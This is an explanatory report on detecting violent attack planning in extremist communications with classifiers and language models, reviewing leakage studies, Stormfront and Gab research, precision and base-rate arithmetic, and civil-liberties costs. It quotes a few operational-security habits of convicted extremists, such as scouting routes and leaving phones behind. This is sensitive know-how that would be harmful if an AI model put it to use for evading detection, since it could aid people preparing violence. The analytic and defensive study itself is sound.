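# Using Language Models to Detect Attack Planning in Extremist Communications, and the Costs to Civil Liberties

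## What counts as operational planning, and who looks for it?

Police forces, intelligence agencies, schools, online platforms and AI companies search text for signs that someone is preparing violence. Until recently they relied on human readers, lists of suspicious words and fairly simple statistical programs. They can now also use language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text that can classify, summarise or answer questions about new text. Searching can save lives because attackers often tell somebody beforehand, and a warning may reach the right person in time. But a search that catches the rare attacker also covers people who plan nothing, puts some of them under suspicion, and may deter others from writing or asking things that are lawful.

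Three invented messages give an idea of what the searchers have to tell apart.

- "They have ruined this country and every one of them deserves to burn."
- "In my novel a man bombs a railway station. How would detectives work out afterwards that it was him?"
- "Saturday the 14th, the Mill Street market, noon, when it's full. Leave your phone at home."

The rant expresses an ugly belief but gives no indication of what its writer will do. The novelist discusses violence in some detail but doesn't want any to happen. The market message contains no violent words, ideology or enemy, yet it is the most likely of these to be a step towards an attack, though it could also come from someone arranging a phone-free lunch with a friend.

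### Belief, talk and preparation

The US government guide *Countering Violent Extremism* (2014) defines radicalization as the process by which people come to believe that violence for social or political change is necessary and justified. Mobilization is the process by which they act on that belief, by preparing violence, committing it or giving it material support. The guide describes both processes as "dynamic, not linear". Most people who radicalize never mobilize. *Faces of radicalism* (Wolfowicz, Perry and colleagues, 2020) cites an estimate that fewer than 1% go on to commit terrorism offences.

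Operational planning is the concrete part of mobilization: choosing a target, acquiring means, settling the timing and avoiding the police. The fullest public list of its outward signs is *US Violent Extremist Mobilization Indicators* (2025), a booklet by the National Counterterrorism Center, the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security. It groups 42 signs by how close violence may be. "Motivation" signs are behaviors that build or communicate violent beliefs and need not point to any attack. They include praising past attackers and even threatening violence against particular people or groups. "Preparation" signs, such as seeking the blueprints of a target, suggest an attack within weeks or months. "Mobilization" signs suggest an attack within days or hours. They include a dry run, an unusual goodbye, and a statement of specific details such as the target, the time frame and who will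 do what.

"Mobilization" is therefore much narrower in the booklet than in the 2014 guide, where it also covers earlier preparation. The wider sense is more useful for analyzing text, since someone who spends three months scouting a building is plainly acting on their beliefs.

The list is of limited help with the invented messages. The rant comes close to the motivation signs. The market message would match the entry on target and time frame only if the writer intends violence, which the message doesn't state. The novelist could match a preparation sign by asking a few more questions about stations. NCTC, FBI and DHS warn that many of the signs may be lawful or constitutionally protected and should not be the sole basis for an investigation, and that some plotters deliberately avoid open threats.

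Leakage means telling others, on purpose or not, of an intent to do harm. Mary Ellen O'Toole introduced the term in an FBI study of school shootings in 2000. Meloy and O'Toole (2011), in *The Concept of Leakage in Threat Assessment*, later narrowed it to communication with a third party, which separates it from a direct threat to the victim or the police. The distinction matters in practice because, in one US study they review, none of the 43 people who attacked or killed public figures had threatened the target directly. Most of the wider sample of 83 had made some kind of threat about the target, usually to family, friends or co-workers.

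Leakage is easy to recognise afterwards. Five months before Charles Whitman shot people from the University of Texas tower in 1966, he told a university psychiatrist that he had fantasised about shooting people from it with a rifle. The psychiatrist did not report it, and later explained that other students often made similar references to violence, which was probably true.

Meloy and O'Toole's definition allows for means of communication "yet to be invented", which arguably include chatbots. In March 2026 a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. According to 박 (2026), in *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*, a report for the Korean news site iNews24, he had recorded her hobbies and the places she went, and he described waiting for her in a gym car park, shooting her if she rejected him, and then killing himself.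 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reported him to the FBI, and Florida police arrested him. He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation. The case involved no extremist ideology, but he had specified a target, place, time and method. It is less certain that he had the means, because he claimed to have bought a rifle, a pistol and a shotgun, but his lawyer later said that he owned no guns.

### Extremist content and planned attacks

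Much of the software that companies and researchers describe as detecting extremism looks for extremist text. Software that detects planned attacks would have to identify intent. People can write extremist text with no plan to attack anyone, and someone planning an attack may not write any.

The European Union's 2021 regulation on terrorist content online covers material that incites or solicits terrorist offences, gives instruction in weapons or methods for committing them, or threatens to commit them. It exempts material published for artistic, journalistic, educational or research purposes. This protects the novelist's finished book but not the question she typed while writing it, because the regulation concerns only what reaches the public. The rant might count as incitement if it created a real danger of an offence, though a perfect detector of attacks would ignore it. The market message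 would not count as terrorist content, so even a perfect content filter would let it through. The regulation treats filtering content and detecting attacks separately, and a European Commission report on its application notes that a separate provision deals with notifying the authorities of an imminent threat to life.

Wolfowicz and colleagues also argue that most studies of automated "radicalization" detection distinguish radicals from the general population rather than identify terrorists, and that some wrongly assume the results carry over because terrorists are simply very radical radicals. If radicals and terrorists use the same vocabulary, and radicals are far more numerous, then nearly all the radical language such a program finds comes from people who will never attack anybody. A program that recognizes radical language better would mostly find more of these people.

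Two moderators can read the rant and agree on whether it breaks a rule, but they would need facts from outside the text to check whether the market message belongs to a plot. Sometimes the answer also depends on a decision its writer has not yet made.

### Four kinds of watcher

Online platforms can see everything their users post in public, and their private messages unless encryption prevents it. They can normally delete posts or close accounts. In the EU, they must also comply with a removal order under the 2021 regulation within one hour of an authority issuing it. The regulation imposes no general duty to monitor, but Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act, *Notification of suspicions of criminal offences*, requires a platform that learns of a suspected crime threatening someone's life or safety to tell the police promptly. Exactly which offences this duty covers is unsettled. The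 European Commission's *Factual Summary Report on the targeted consultation on the notification of suspicions* (2026) describes a seven-week consultation of interested parties on the question, which ended on 9 January 2026. Under the United States Code's *Voluntary disclosure of customer communications or records* (2010), a communications provider may not normally disclose what its customers write, but it may tell the government if it believes in good faith that an emergency involves danger of death or serious injury.

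Police and intelligence agencies see what is public, what others report to them, and private messages they can legally obtain. Of those who look for attack planning, only they can search a home or make an arrest. American police share reports of suspicious activity under a national standard, which defines it as behaviour "reasonably indicative of pre-operational planning". *Ninth Circuit Upholds the Standard for Use of Terrorist-Related Information* (University of Cincinnati Law Review, 2019) describes the appeal ruling that upheld the standard. Police may notice someone and still lack legal grounds to act. Meloy and O'Toole recount how Finnish police interviewed Matti Saari in 2008 over YouTube videos of himself firing a gun. He kept the weapon because his licence was valid and he had broken no law, and the next day he killed ten people at his college.

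Schools get less attention in this debate, although they read more of what teenagers write than almost anyone. Teachers see essays and drawings, and a school can usually inspect what pupils write on school accounts and devices. NCTC, FBI and DHS name teachers and school officials among the people likely to notice warning signs, and the web page for their booklet, NCTC's *U.S. Violent Extremism Mobilization Indicators, 2025 Edition* (2025), offers a supplement for the education sector. A school can call parents, bring in a counsellor, exclude the pupil or call the police, but it sees less of a pupil once it has excluded him. Red Lake High School in Minnesota expelled Jeffrey Weise in 2004 on suspicion of threatening to "shoot up the school", and he moved to home schooling. In March 2005, aged 16, he killed nine people and himself.

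AI companies are the newest group to look for attack planning, and in one respect they are the best placed, because people send chatbots questions and fantasies that they would never post. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes automated detection followed by human review, after which the company can ban the user or, if it sees an imminent and credible risk to others, notify the police. Reviewers may refer a user to the police even if the user never spelled out target, means and timing. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, also reports users to the police. Wilkins (2026) reported in October, in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, that a Florida woman faces a second-degree felony charge after telling Claude about violent ideas.

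So the novelist's question could lead to a deleted post, an awkward meeting at school, a closed account or a visit from detectives, depending on where she typed it.

### Counting the mistakes

Most of this monitoring begins with a classifier, a program that assigns text or accounts to categories such as "planning" and "not planning". Pohjonen, in *'Terrorism Informatics' Part IV*, describes the usual method. People label a large set of examples by hand, then developers train the program on part of the set and test it on the rest. When the program puts a message in the "planning" category, it raises a flag, which marks a text or account for attention before any human has judged it.

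Suppose a classifier processes 1,000 messages, of which 20 really belong to a plan. The numbers are invented.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real planning | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Harmless | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of searched messages that are real cases, here 20 of 1,000, or 2%. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the program flags, here 18 of 20, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages that it wrongly flags, here 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are real cases, here only 18 of 67, or about 27%.

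People often confuse the last two measures. In this table, the program wrongly flags one harmless message in twenty, which sounds tolerable, but nearly three-quarters of its flags are mistakes. Overall accuracy is also misleading, because the program classifies 949 messages correctly, while a program that never flagged anything would classify 980 correctly.

Precision also depends on how common real cases are. If the 1,000 included two real cases instead of twenty, the same sensitivity and false-positive rate would give a precision below 4%, and in any real population attackers are far rarer than two in 1,000.

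All these figures reflect any mistakes the labellers made. Pohjonen, quoting the policy researcher Emma Llansó, points out that "accuracy" for such tools usually means agreement with a human's verdict on the same text, whether or not the human was right. This is a serious problem for detecting attack planning, because real examples are few and people who abandon a plot or hide it well seldom appear in training data.

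### What language models changed

Older tools mainly looked for words such as "martyr" or "heil hitler", which opponents of extremism also use. Developers then added sentiment analysis, which scores whether the emotion around a word is positive or negative, but Wolfowicz and colleagues note that it handles context and sarcasm poorly. On the invented messages, a keyword tool would probably flag the rant, might well flag the novelist for using the word "bombs", and would not flag the market message.

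A language model can process a whole passage, and its operator can ask in ordinary words whether the writer is describing a plan, a grievance or a plot for a book. It can also take earlier messages into account, so "Leave your phone at home" can be read as more suspicious after a month of messages about nails and timers. OpenAI says that on its own service, a message that seems harmless alone can form part of a worrying pattern within a long conversation or across several. The company published no error rates with this account.

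Language used to be another barrier because somebody had to compile and update a keyword list for every language and dialect. One language model can now handle dozens of languages, though not equally well. Slang is harder for models to handle. *IYKYK* (2025), which tested language models on the coded vocabulary of extremist groups, describes that vocabulary as specialised, often subtle and quick to change.

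A person reading 250 words a minute needs fifty hours to read 750,000 words, while one of the smaller commercial language models can process them for less than a dollar. When reading was expensive, someone first had to decide whose messages were worth reading, and that decision usually needed a reason. Pohjonen, drawing on the scholar Timme Bisgaard Munk, separates searches that start from a known suspect, which are ordinary police work in digital form, from searches for suspicious patterns across everybody's data. Low-cost models make the second kind of search practical for text, so a person can now become a suspect because of the search, even if no one had a reason to look at them before.

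## Does the writing of people who attack differ from that of people who only talk?

A program that searches text can only catch attackers who have written something. Across studies, the share of attackers who reveal themselves beforehand ranges from just under half to nearly nine in ten. But attackers tend to write about their opinions and are more likely to share the plan itself in conversation.

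### How often attackers tell somebody

In *Lone Actor Terrorist Attack Planning and Preparation*, Schuurman, Bakker and colleagues (2018) coded 198 variables for each of 55 people who had carried out or prepared terrorist attacks alone in Europe and North America. Of these, 62% had contact with radicals or extremists, and 86% had told other people about their extreme convictions. 58% had given someone the impression that they were involved in something suspicious and possibly violent. A third had talked of wanting to commit an attack without saying what kind, but only 26% had disclosed a specific intention, such as killing a particular person.

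Most of them were also careless. Only 26% took any steps to keep the plot secret, and only 6% protected their data. On average they voiced their convictions first and their intentions later, and most kinds of preparation began only after they had started talking. All this started months or even years before the attack, so there is usually time to act on a warning. But Schuurman and colleagues point out that the few who stay quiet and take precautions are among the most dangerous. One example is Anders Breivik, who murdered 77 people in Norway in 2011.

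About fourteen of the 55 people (26%) disclosed a specific intention. Of those, 71% did so offline and 29% online, so roughly four of the 55 disclosed one online. Vaguer wishes to hurt somebody appeared online as often as offline.

The 86% figure is probably too high. Schuurman and colleagues started from an existing list of 119 lone actors, kept the 43 with the richest information about planning, and added 12 more well-documented cases. Attackers who told nobody leave less for courts and journalists to record, so they are less likely to be included.

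*Lone-Actor Terrorism* (Ellis and Pantucci, 2016) reports a much lower figure from the Countering Lone-Actor Terrorism project, which collected 120 cases across Europe and found that 46% of the attackers leaked. The gap may be due to thinner records, because the project relied on public reporting that often lacked the details the researchers wanted. The project's definition of leakage can't explain the gap, because it counted any sign of extreme views as well as any sign of intent.

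Ellis and Pantucci also looked at who received the leaks. Among religiously inspired attackers, 45% of the leakage went to friends or family. Among right-wing attackers only 18% did, and 41% appeared on the internet. If about 46% of right-wing attackers leaked, fewer than one in five did so online, because the 41% is a share of the leakage and not of the attackers. One of them told a forum of the neo-Nazi group Combat 18 to watch television on Sunday because he would be the star. He gave a day but no target, place or method.

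*An exploratory analysis of leakage warning behavior in lone-actor terrorists* (Rose and Morrison, 2021) separated leakage into three kinds, which makes its count the most useful for building a detector. It used court records on 31 people convicted in the United States over attacks or plots inspired by the Islamic State, or ISIS, between 2014 and 2019. Of the 31 people, 26 leaked. Of these, 23 expressed support for ISIS or for violence, 25 expressed an intent to attack, and 20 gave specifics of the plan. Most of those who expressed support did so online and in writing (18 of 23), but fewer than half shared intent (11 of 25) or specifics (7 of 20) online. They shared intent and specifics more often in speech, mainly with people they believed were fellow ISIS sympathisers. Online, they mostly shared these through messaging apps, and nobody announced an intent to attack on Twitter.

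Some of those sympathisers worked for the FBI. An undercover agent or informant was in contact with 22 of the 26 who leaked, and with none of the five who didn't. One man told an informant that he wanted to shoot up a Hindu temple, and the informant asked when he was thinking of doing it. So people gave part of what Rose and Morrison count as leaked specifics because somebody asked for them. Rose and Morrison also concede that telling a co-conspirator may simply be planning. Dropping everybody who leaked only to supposed sympathisers leaves 22 of the 31.

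Only two of the 26 leakers started their attack, compared with three of the five people who kept quiet. Leakage probably lets the police step in, but five people is a very small group for comparison. The sample also includes only people who were convicted, so it leaves out attackers who died.

Even a program that read every public post and private message without making a mistake would find details of the plan for only seven of Rose and Morrison's 31 people, and a specific intention for about four of Schuurman and colleagues' 55. Better software can't raise those numbers, because the others never put this in a post or message. The program could find expressions of support from many more of them, but huge numbers of harmless people write those too.

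The strongest reply is that most of the 55 cases predate 2011. People type much more now, and none of these counts includes conversations with chatbots. The Florida man who described his plan to ChatGPT might once have told a friend in person, or told nobody. The share of attackers who leave something in text may well have risen, but these studies can't show by how much.

They also can't show whether leakage separates attackers from anyone else, because they include only attackers and plotters. Rose and Morrison mention an earlier comparison of school shooters with other pupils who had caused concern. Five of the eight warning behaviours that threat assessors use were significantly more common among the shooters, but leakage was not one of them.

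### Comparing people who share the same beliefs

Brown, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Online Signals of Extremist Mobilization*, did include people who had not acted. They compared 26 convicted right-wing extremists with 48 who held similar views but had no conviction. The posts came from Gab, a social network popular with the far right, the chat service Discord, and Iron March, a fascist forum. The researchers removed one user who had written 34,345 posts, almost a sixth of the total, along with all posts of fewer than four words. That left 119,473 posts, 32,619 of them by convicted users.

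First, one researcher, who did not know which users had convictions, read and coded 32,785 posts by ten convicted and ten unconvicted users of similar standing in the movement. A second person recoded 2,000 of the posts and agreed very closely. The coding used nine categories, and convicted users had written more in seven of them, including weapons, threats, offline action and operational security (ways to avoid detection). One post on operational security advised scouting the area beforehand and knowing how to get there and leave. Another warned that carrying almost any electronic device could give away your location, much like "Leave your phone at home" in the invented market message. The two groups did not differ in how much they debated ideology with each other, or in how often they incited violence, which was rare in both.

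Next they tried to do the same thing at scale with topic modelling, a statistical method that groups words that tend to occur in the same posts, without being given the topics in advance. The researchers tried every number of topics from three to twenty and found that four matched their hand-coded categories best. They named the four topics Online Communication, Hate Speech, Violent Action and Ideology. The model represented each post as a mixture of these topics, such as 40% hate speech, 40% violent action and 10% each of the others. They chose not to use pretrained language models, partly so that they could inspect exactly what the program was doing.

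Finally they trained random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees, to tell whether a convicted user had written a batch of ten posts. The inputs were the topic mixtures and, in some versions, the length of the posts and counts of links and punctuation. They kept all of a user's posts together when dividing the data, so the program was always tested on people whose posts were not in its training data. Otherwise it could have scored well just by recognising individual writing styles.

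Unconvicted users wrote 8,705 of the 11,979 batches, so a program that always answered "not convicted" would be right 72.7% of the time. The table compares this baseline with the four-topic models.

| | Always "not convicted" | Topics only | Topics, length and punctuation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 72.7% | 73.4% | 76.7% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 50.9% | 63.5% |
| AUC | 0.5 | 0.580 | 0.713 |
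| F1 score | 0 | 0.120 | 0.405 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the program's success rates on the two groups, so guessing would give 50%. AUC is the chance that the program gives a random batch from a convicted user a higher score than a random batch from someone else. The F1 score combines precision and sensitivity, with 1 being perfect. The full model did about as well with fifteen topics as with four.

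These results are weak. The averages imply that the best model recognised roughly a third of the convicted users' batches and wrongly flagged about 7% of the others. Using topics alone was barely better than guessing, and adding post length and punctuation helped more than the topics had.

To find what drove the predictions, Brown and colleagues scrambled one feature at a time and measured how much worse the program performed. Violent Action mattered most among the topics, and in the fifteen-topic version it mattered more than any other feature. Posts were more likely to come from convicted users if they had more talk of violent action, more words and more punctuation, and less likely if they had more ideology and hate speech. The researchers conclude that people who act are busy acquiring know-how, and that expressing extreme beliefs does not distinguish them from people who only talk.

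### How much weight 26 people can carry

Brown and colleagues began with 139 offenders and could confidently match about a fifth of them to usernames. Offenders whose accounts can be traced from public sources are presumably the ones who hid least, so this sample can't show whether more careful attackers write differently.

The 26 people had been convicted of a wide range of offences. Three were convicted of an offence involving murder, seven of violent assault and two of plotting an act of terrorism. Seven had possessed terrorist material or weapons, three belonged to a terrorist organisation, three had made violent threats and three had distributed harmful content. These add up to 28, so some people presumably had more than one conviction. At most twelve had killed or assaulted anybody or plotted an attack, so conviction is only a rough proxy for operational planning.

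Conviction is also an imperfect label for people. Those whose preparations the police never noticed are counted as harmless, as are those who act later. The convictions may also result partly from the writing. Some people were convicted of threats or of distributing content, so their words may have been the crime. Others may have come to police attention because they kept talking about guns. A program trained on such cases could be learning to predict who gets caught.

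Each user's posts span between a month and eight years, and the program treated everything a convicted user wrote as a positive example, even posts from years before the offence. Brown and colleagues point out that this shows their signals appear before the act. But it also means the model can't be used to estimate whether an attack is weeks or years away.

The Violent Action topic also seems to reflect people discussing street fights around the 2017 far-right rally in Charlottesville, Virginia, more than somebody quietly preparing a bombing. Its most typical words include "antifa", "Charlottesville", "rally", "torch", "mask" and "punch", along with "gun" and "terrorist". The market message contains none of these words. One post the researchers give as an example of operational security is a joke in which the writer promises that nobody will commit any crimes and adds "isn't that right FBI?"

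The finding on hate is less clear than its reputation suggests. In the hand-coded part, convicted users posted significantly more hateful content, but in the machine-learning part hate speech was associated with the comparison group instead. The second result may be partly due to the method, because the shares of the four topics in a post add up to 100%, so a post with more violent action must have less of something else. The safest reading is that hate doesn't reliably separate the groups in either direction. The choice of comparison group may also have affected the results. Brown and colleagues found many of its 48 members through reports by organisations that campaign against hate, and such reports tend to feature prominent propagandists, who post a lot of ideology because that is their role in the movement.

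An earlier summary of the same project for CREST, a British research centre on security threats that the intelligence services partly fund, suggested a more modest use for the program, narrowing the search by setting aside people who pose less risk. At that stage the program was 84% accurate, or 65% if the two groups count equally, and it recognised 92% of the unconvicted users' posts. These figures imply that it recognised only about 38% of the convicted users' posts, so discarding every post it attributed to unconvicted users would also discard most of the posts by convicted users.

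The study gives some support to the idea that know-how and logistics are better signs than ideology, mostly from the part in which people read the texts. It gives very little support to flagging individuals on this basis. Brown and colleagues advise against doing that, and want the method used only to sort large volumes of data, alongside other evidence. They also accept that the result may not apply beyond English-speaking right-wing extremists.

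### The quieter members of Stormfront

The other main line of work comes from the criminologist Ryan Scrivens and his co-authors, who studied the Canadian section of Stormfront, the largest white supremacist forum. A former extremist with more than ten years in the movement went through about 7,000 usernames and picked out the ones he or she knew, which gave a sample of 49 people who had been violent offline and 50 who had been active in the movement without violence. The violent users had written 12,617 posts and the non-violent users 17,659. In a summary for the Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET), the researchers report that the violent users stood out only by posting less overall. They posted more than the others at first, but their posting then declined faster.

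Scrivens (2022), in *Examining Online Indicators of Extremism among Violent and Non-Violent Right-Wing Extremists*, then coded the content of 3,000 posts, including some by ordinary members of the section, for ideology, personal grievances and 23 signs of mobilization. Here are some of the counts he published with GNET.

| Type of post | Non-violent | Violent | Other members |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
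| Any ideology | 1,328 | 748 | 857 |
| Any sign of mobilization | 277 | 157 | 189 |
| Pushing others to action | 150 | 46 | 91 |
| Slogans, flags and symbols | 21 | 61 | 26 |
| Evading the police | 4 | 0 | 7 |
| Asking for technical expertise | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Asking about specific targets | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The non-violent users look more dangerous on almost every measure. They posted far more ideological content and did far more to push others towards violence, perhaps because they saw themselves as the movement's thinkers and had less to hide. The violent users stand out only for their slogans and symbols. Ranking these users by how alarming their posts were would therefore put the non-violent group above the violent one.

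Nine of the 23 signs, including asking about targets, trying to obtain illegal material and saying goodbye, did not occur in any group. Most of what Scrivens counts as mobilization is recruiting and urging others on. Operational planning hardly appears in this data, so the study can't show whether violent people write about it differently.

Later evidence is more mixed. Scrivens compared the busiest 1% of days with other days, and reported in GNET (2024) that violent users produced more signs of mobilization than non-violent users on the busiest days (147 against 92), but fewer on other days (79 against 140). In *Differentiating Online Posting Behaviours of Violent and Non-Violent Right-Wing Extremists*, Scrivens (2022) reported that non-violent users who joined early in the section's life wrote more than those who joined later, while violent users who joined early wrote less than those who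 joined later.

*Understanding the Online Posting Behaviours of Violent and Non-Violent Right-Wing Extremists* (Scrivens and Chermak, 2025), which looks back over the whole project, describes a group of violent users who posted little, then became more active and urged others to violence shortly before they stopped posting for good. If this pattern held elsewhere, it would be a useful warning sign, because it depends on a change in one person's behaviour rather than on how extreme the person sounds.

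Their practical advice is that analysts should worry less about people who post constantly and more about those who post rarely, but this would be hard to follow on Stormfront. The section held about 125,000 posts by about 7,000 authors, or around 18 each. The violent users averaged 257 posts, which was fewer than the 353 averaged by the non-violent activists whom the informant had picked, but far more than the average for the section. (A few prolific people may be pulling these averages up.) An analyst looking for rare posters would have thousands of accounts to get through, and on these numbers most of the known violent users would not be among them.

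The labels are also less reliable than in Brown and colleagues' study because they rest on one former extremist's memory, although the researchers asked for the reasons behind each choice. The dates of the violence are unknown, so some posts may have been written after it, and some gaps in posting may be time spent in prison. A violent user in the Stormfront studies is someone who was violent at some point, perhaps in a brawl, which is quite different from being about to attack.

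Still, both groups found that the amount people talk about ideology does not distinguish those who act from those who don't, and on Stormfront the most vocal ideologues were mostly non-violent. This is the best-supported finding in this small field, because the two teams used different forums, labels and methods. It also fits the criticism by Wolfowicz and colleagues that software trained to find radicals mostly identifies people with radical views, not people likely to attack.

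Talk of avoiding the police was more common among the convicted Discord users Brown and colleagues studied, but absent among the violent Stormfront members Scrivens studied. The Stormfront numbers are tiny, so the difference may be noise. The venue may also explain it. Anybody can read Stormfront, and its violent members had good reason to expect that police and anti-racist groups were doing so. Discord is a chat service, where people may speak more freely. The plotters Rose and Morrison studied also kept specifics for conversations and messaging apps. If venue is the explanation, the most useful text is where searching is most intrusive.

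### Who belongs in the comparison group

A study's results depend heavily on whom it compares attackers with. Lane, Holmes and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting the descent into extremism and terrorism*, trained a classifier on 839 Wikiquote quotations from terrorists, extremists, campaigners and politicians. It detected terrorism correctly 97% of the time, but its task was much easier than the one on which Brown and colleagues reached 76.7%. Wikiquote collects memorable lines by well-known people, and a terrorist's memorable lines differ so much from a politician's that police don't need software to tell them apart.

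Comparing attackers with extremists who share their beliefs is much better, and is the main strength of both Brown and colleagues' work and Scrivens's. But it leaves out people who write about logistics for harmless reasons. CREST's *Modelling Online Engagement Patterns To Infer Risk* describes a separate study in which a classifier trained on 7,592 tweets by 759 people predicted with 80% accuracy which of them had attended a mass protest that day. The protesters had been using their phones to plan logistics and to tell people that they were there. A detector that followed Brown and colleagues' advice and ignored ideology would therefore rely on talk of times, places and arrangements, which also picks out people exercising their right to protest.

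A working detector has to distinguish attackers from people who alarmed somebody by writing what looked like a plan but never acted on it. Some were joking or writing a novel, and others were angry that day and calmer the next. The comparison of school shooters with other worrying pupils came close to this test, and leakage did not separate the two groups. Police forces and platforms must hold thousands of cases in which someone raised alarm but did not attack. None of the studies here uses them, probably because the files are private and because it's hard to show that a person who did nothing was never going to attack.

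Nobody appears to have tested Brown and colleagues' model on a new set of people. Their article, printed in January 2026, is the same study that appeared online in 2024. In December 2025, Scrivens and Chermak were still asking for larger samples and for replications on other platforms. They noted that the existing comparisons used 99 users in their own study, 26 in Brown and colleagues' study, and nine manifestos in another.

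Wright, Lane and Shults (2026), in *Language Predicts Identity Fusion Across Cultures and Reveals Divergent Pathways to Violence*, used language models to score how far a writer's sense of self has merged with a group or cause, which psychologists call identity fusion. They applied the score to eighteen manifestos, cut into 5,263 pieces. They expected writers with an ideology to score higher than writers with a personal grievance, such as bullying or a lost job, but found almost no difference. All eighteen manifestos came from people they class as extremists or violent, so the study cannot show how attackers differ from people who hold the same views but do not attack.

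Wright and colleagues are more useful as critics of an older tool, the Violence Risk Index, which counts phrases that suggest fusion, such as words for family. Its developers removed false positives by hand before reporting results. Without that filtering, the index does no better than chance even on the texts used to build it, according to earlier work that Wright and colleagues cite. Wright and colleagues are promoting a rival method, so they aren't neutral, but testing the index on the same manifestos used to build it is still a serious flaw.

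Their own score was tested more fairly on people who had separately filled in a questionnaire about fusion, and it correlated moderately with their answers (0.31 to 0.55). These people were 85 adults in Britain and Singapore describing a religious conversion or renewal, and 33 members of two Singapore churches explaining what Sunday services meant to them. Some of them scored high, though as far as anyone knows they have never attacked anybody.

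## How do language models read extremist text, and how accurate are they?

The first software for finding extremist text searched for words on a list. Developers then trained classifiers on labelled posts, gave some models extra training on extremist forums, and most recently began giving general language models a written policy to apply. The later methods generally agree with human readers more often. Hardly anyone has tested whether any of these methods can identify a person who is planning an attack.

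### Word lists and trained classifiers

A word list flags every message that contains a listed word. TF-IDF, a common refinement, gives more weight to words that are frequent in one text and rare in others, so "martyr" counts for more than "Saturday". Both methods ignore word order, so "police shot protesters" and "protesters shot police" get the same result.

Lane and colleagues trained several classifiers on their 839 Wikiquote quotations, which came from 48 people. The version that used single words recognised 94% of the moderate quotations but often mistook extremist and terrorist ones for moderate. They then used an early language model to turn each quotation into 512 numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings, and trained the classifier on those. This version recognised 97% of the terrorist quotations. In a separate test without the terrorist quotations, it recognised 81% of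 the extremist ones.

Both figures are sensitivities. The first is based on only 28 quotations, so 97% means the program missed one. It also wrongly flagged about 5% of the other 811, or roughly 40, so more than half of its flags were mistakes. To catch all 28, it would have had to wrongly flag about 80.

Lane and colleagues' larger aim was to follow a person's attitudes over time. They treated each quotation as an imprecise measurement of the speaker's state of mind and combined the measurements with a Kalman filter, a method engineers use to track moving objects from noisy sensor readings. They demonstrated this on Osama bin Laden, whose track starts in the extremist region and moves into the terrorist region after 2001, by which time he had already ordered the September 11 attacks. Only about a quarter of the quotations from people they classed as terrorists (five of the 48, going by the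 published proportions) sounded terrorist to the raters.

The best-known accuracy figures in this field come from the British Home Office, which in February 2018 announced a classifier built with the company ASI Data Science and trained on more than a thousand ISIS videos. The Home Office said the tool could detect 94% of the group's propaganda with 99.995% accuracy, meaning it would wrongly flag about 50 of a million ordinary videos. That would be useful to a platform that wanted to block ISIS videos, but the figures don't measure how well the tool could find plots, because it only sorted videos into propaganda and everything else.

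Language models have greatly improved the sorting of text. Nguyen, Wilson and Dalins (2025), in *Large Language Models for Detection of Life-Threatening Texts*, mixed 915 threatening texts with 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 harmless ones. They trained each program on 90% of the texts and tested it on the rest. The table shows the F1 scores. BERT is an early language model that takes account of the words on both sides of each word. Gemma, Mistral and Llama-2 are newer and larger, though still small by current standards.

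| Method | 1,000 harmless | 5,000 harmless | 10,000 harmless |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TF-IDF | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| BERT | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Gemma | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Mistral | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Llama-2 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.90 |

The older methods performed much worse as threats became rarer, while Mistral and Llama-2 continued to perform well. The published scores in the last column imply that Llama-2 found 82 of the 95 threats in the test set and wrongly flagged six of 997 harmless texts.

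The program would probably be less accurate in real use than those six mistakes suggest. The harmless texts came from collections that other researchers had rated as not hateful, so few of them would have resembled threats. A crime novel, a furious rant or a news report about a threat would be much harder to classify. Many of the threats were also artificial, since 606 of them came from a dataset whose contributors made up hateful posts to fool detectors.

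### Extra training on extremist forums

Developers often remove toxic text from a model's training data so that the model won't reproduce it. *IYKYK* points out that this can make the model worse at recognising such language for moderators. The filtering is unlikely to catch everything. *Beyond the pale* (2026) searched a sample of AI training data and found that about one in 2,000 documents was extremist, which it treats as a lower bound.

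One remedy is to add some of this language back through further training. *IYKYK* collected 19.4 million posts from Stormfront and from Incels, a forum for men who blame women for their lack of sexual relationships. It took a language model built for social media text and trained it further on about nine million posts from each forum, hiding words and having the model predict them. It then trained the model on labelled texts for two tasks, rating how urgently a text called for intervention and rating how radical it was.

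In the best versions, the extra training raised F1, averaged across the categories, from 0.65 to 0.69 on urgency and from 0.57 to 0.62 on radicalism. Training on incel posts alone helped, even though the labelled texts were mainly jihadist and far-right. This suggests that extremist groups share some habits of language, though the model may just have benefited from more training on forum posts. The gains in French were smaller, which is unsurprising because the forum posts are mostly in English.

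A gain of four or five points is useful, but a model that scores 0.62 still makes many mistakes. Both tasks also measure how a text sounds to a reader. A reader could call for urgent intervention in response to somebody's despair or hatred, even when there is no plan.

### Giving a model a written policy

In the newest method, which requires no additional training, an operator writes a policy in ordinary language and gives it to a general language model along with the message. The model produces a label and usually some reasons.

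Under an invented example policy, a message counts as operational planning if the writer seems to intend real violence and gives at least one concrete detail, such as a target, a time, a weapon or a way to avoid the police. Fiction, jokes, news, quotation and criticism of violence don't count. The model must list the evidence in the message, check the exceptions, and then give a score from 0 to 10. The operator's software flags any message that scores 7 or more.

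A language model writes one piece of text at a time, and each piece depends on what came before, so listing the evidence can affect the score only if the model does it first. The list also helps a human reviewer, although it may not accurately record how the model reached its answer.

This is how the three messages should come out if a model applies the policy correctly.

| Message | Intent to harm | Concrete details | Exception | Result |
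| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rant | A wish that people would burn | None | None | No flag |
| Novelist | Only the character's | Bombing, a station, avoiding detection | Fiction | No flag |
| Market | None stated | Place, time, a crowd, no phones | None | No flag |

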